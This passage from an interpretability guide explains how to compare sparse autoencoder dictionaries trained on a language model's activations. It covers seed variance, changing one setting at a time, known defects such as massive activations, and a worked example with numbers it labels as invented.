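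Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial benchmark compares five designs on known features. Matryoshka SAEs had the most accurate latents, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, but they did worse at a low L0, apparently because many of their latents died. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones missed, reconstructed the vectors best but recovered the features poorly.

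The data could also change the ranking. When the strength of each feature varied more from input to input, ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty learned the most accurate directions of the five designs. The best activation function may therefore depend on the text and the layer, even when the purpose is fixed.

### A procedure for comparing dictionaries

Suppose two dictionaries support conflicting claims about a network. The checks below are ordered so that those that could settle the dispute early come before those that take more work.

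1. Name the purpose and the target. Write down the disputed claim, what it is for, the place in the network, and the text on which to compare the dictionaries. If the activation vectors come from different places, the dictionaries may both be right about different things.

2. Measure the difference between seeds. Do this at both dictionaries' settings, because agreement between seeds changes with the settings, as Paulo and Belrose found. Two runs at each give a rough estimate, but a significance test needs more. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, shuffle the scores of two groups of runs and count how often chance produces an equally large gap. With three runs per group, the lowest possible *p*-value is 0.10, and with four it is about 0.03. They used 13.

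3. Change one setting at a time. Start from one dictionary and give it the other's width, then its data, and so on, restoring the original value each time. Hidden implementation details count as settings too.

4. Rule out known defects. These include an L0 far below the elbow, a dictionary so narrow that it mixes features, many dead latents, too little training data, and shrinkage from an L1 penalty.

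5. Check the disputed latents by intervention or with labelled examples. Start with those that the claim depends on. The optimal-transport method of Suvorikova and colleagues can suggest others that contribute a lot to the difference.

6. Look for a translation. A broad latent may have split, two features may have combined, or one training text may have contained too few examples. A good explanation also predicts something that one can test, such as which retrained dictionary should gain the missing latent.

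7. Only then call what is left a difference of viewpoint. This applies to latents that are accurate and whose absence from the other dictionary has an explanation, provided each dictionary is better for some stated purpose.

Baker and Li show how much the hidden details in the third step can matter. They studied a variational SAE, which adds random noise to its activations. Without the noise, its training loss is mathematically the same as that of a TopK SAE with a penalty on squared activations. Yet the two gave clearly different results until Baker and Li matched five implementation details, such as the initial scale of the decoder.

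Matching that scale made the two SAEs use their latents about equally evenly, but it also made their explained variance differ, at 0.828 against 0.846. With all five details matched, the difference was only 0.0003. Another of the details, an adjustment to how the decoder learns, had a large effect on its own in the SAEs with a penalty but no detectable effect in a TopK SAE without the penalty. So an experiment that changes one setting at a time measures that setting's effect only for the values at which the other settings were held.

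For the fourth step, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes a defect that can look like a serious disagreement. In some networks, a few huge activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Each training run rebuilds this direction from a different set of latents, and those latents dominate any ranking by importance. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

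Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected networks, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Without this step, two people who compared only their most important latents might have concluded that they had found very different views of the network.

The labelled tests in the fifth step are also noisy. Chanin scored one unchanged SAE five times and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. The threshold was 0.008 for a classifier using five latents, averaged over 113 tasks. For targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether deleting 50 latents harms only the intended concept, it was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094. These thresholds don't account for differences between training runs.

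A claim that doesn't depend on particular latents may need only the first few steps. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) ranks the effects of changing a text's script, wording, language and meaning, in that order. The ranking held when L0 was raised and, separately, when the dictionaries were 16 times as wide. Changing both together would still be worthwhile, but a reader can believe the ranking without matching any latents.

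### An invented case

All the numbers in this case are invented. Two teams study the residual stream after layer 12 of the same chat model. Team A's dictionary has a latent for health topics, and team B's has one for requests for medical advice. Team B claims that the network distinguishes such requests from other talk about health. Team A denies this because its dictionary has no latent for them.

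The teams run both dictionaries on the same conversations and find that 70% of A's latents have no counterpart in B. They then retrain A with a new seed, and again with one of B's settings at a time. The last column gives the share of A's latents that have no counterpart in the retrained dictionary.

| Change | A's setting | B's setting | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | | | 40% |
| Width | 16,384 | 65,536 | 52% |
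| Training data | Web text | Chat | 55% |
| L0 | 60 | 200 | 48% |
| Activation function | TopK | JumpReLU | 43% |
| All four settings | | | 70% |

Changing only the seed leaves 40% of latents unmatched. Changing each of the four other settings separately adds 12, 15, 8 and 3 percentage points to that, or 38 in total, but changing all four together adds only 30. If chat data and extra width would each displace the same latent, that latent is included in both single-change figures but only once in the combined figure.

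We can instead look at the share of matches that survives each change. Across seeds, 60% of A's latents have a match. Changing the width leaves 48%, which is 80% of those matches. The new data preserves 75% of them, the new L0 87% and the new activation function 95%. If the four changes acted independently, the share still matched would be

$$0.60 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 \times 0.87 \times 0.95 \approx 0.30,$$

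leaving 70% unmatched, as the teams observed. So the mismatch between 38 and 30 doesn't show that the settings interact in any special way.

It still isn't possible to say how much of the difference is due to width, because the answer depends on the order in which the teams change the settings, and neither order is more correct. Changing the width first lowers the match rate by 12 points. Changing it last lowers the rate by only about 7, because fewer matches are left to lose.

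The agreement with 70% doesn't prove independence either, since two strong interactions could cancel out. To test every combination, the teams would need to train 16 kinds of dictionary with four seeds each, or 64 runs in total. A smaller test would change only width and L0 together, because the two-feature example gives a reason to suspect that they interact. If they act independently, about 58% of A's latents should be unmatched, and a result far from that would suggest an interaction.

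If repeated comparisons between seeds at A's settings range from 38% to 43%, the 43% for the activation function could be chance, though a small effect is still possible. The teams also need the figure for two seeds at B's settings. If it is 60%, much of the 30-point excess might come from B being less repeatable.

None of these percentages settles the dispute about medical advice. A's L0 of 60 is well below the elbow, which the teams find near 180, and its web text contains few requests for advice. A latent's absence from A is therefore poor evidence about the network.

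The teams next label 200 messages: 100 that ask for medical advice and 100 that mention illness without asking for anything. B's latent is active on 88 of the requests and 6 of the other messages. A's latent is active on 91 of the requests and 84 of the others. When the teams remove the direction of B's latent from the network, the model stops recommending a doctor in 60 of its 100 replies to the requests. Removing the direction of another, equally active latent has this effect in 4 replies.

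Finally, they look for the advice latent in the retrained versions of A. It appears in all four runs with chat data, and in none of the runs that changed only the seed, width, L0 or activation function. This supports the explanation that requests for advice were too rare in web text to get a latent. It also shows why overall percentages are a poor guide to a single latent, since changing the width changed many of A's latents but did not produce this one.

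Team B's claim is therefore well supported, and team A was wrong to deny it. A's latent still accurately detects health topics. If B has only narrower latents for health, each dictionary is better at one job, and this difference is one of viewpoint.

If the seeds at B's settings agree about as well as those at A's, the teams can also conclude that the two groups of settings produce different latents. They can't infer that the data explains half of the excess from the fact that 15 is half of 30, or conclude that the activation function doesn't matter. They also can't call the remaining unmatched latents differences of viewpoint, because many would probably have been unmatched with a new seed alone, and the teams have tested only one of these latents.

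### What to state about the settings

Readers can follow this procedure only if the people who publish a result describe their dictionary fully enough.

| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Target | Network and version, layer, component |
| Training data | Source, number of tokens, length of each stretch, chat formatting |
| Width | Latents trained, and how many are still alive |
| Sparsity | *k* or λ, and the L0 measured on the text that the claim is about |
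| Activation function | The rule during training and afterwards, with any penalty or threshold |
| Seeds | Number of runs, whether the data order changed, and how many latents recurred |
| Implementation | Code version, initial weights, scaling of the activation vectors, extra loss terms |
| Comparison | Matching rule and threshold, and the text used |
| Evidence for a latent | Labelled tests and interventions, with their controls |

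For networks with massive activations, it's also important to report the variance explained outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan found that a dictionary can explain 99.96% of the total variance and still miss 33% of the variance outside that direction.

Publishing a second seed for at least one dictionary in a suite would help too. Readers could then measure the noise for themselves.
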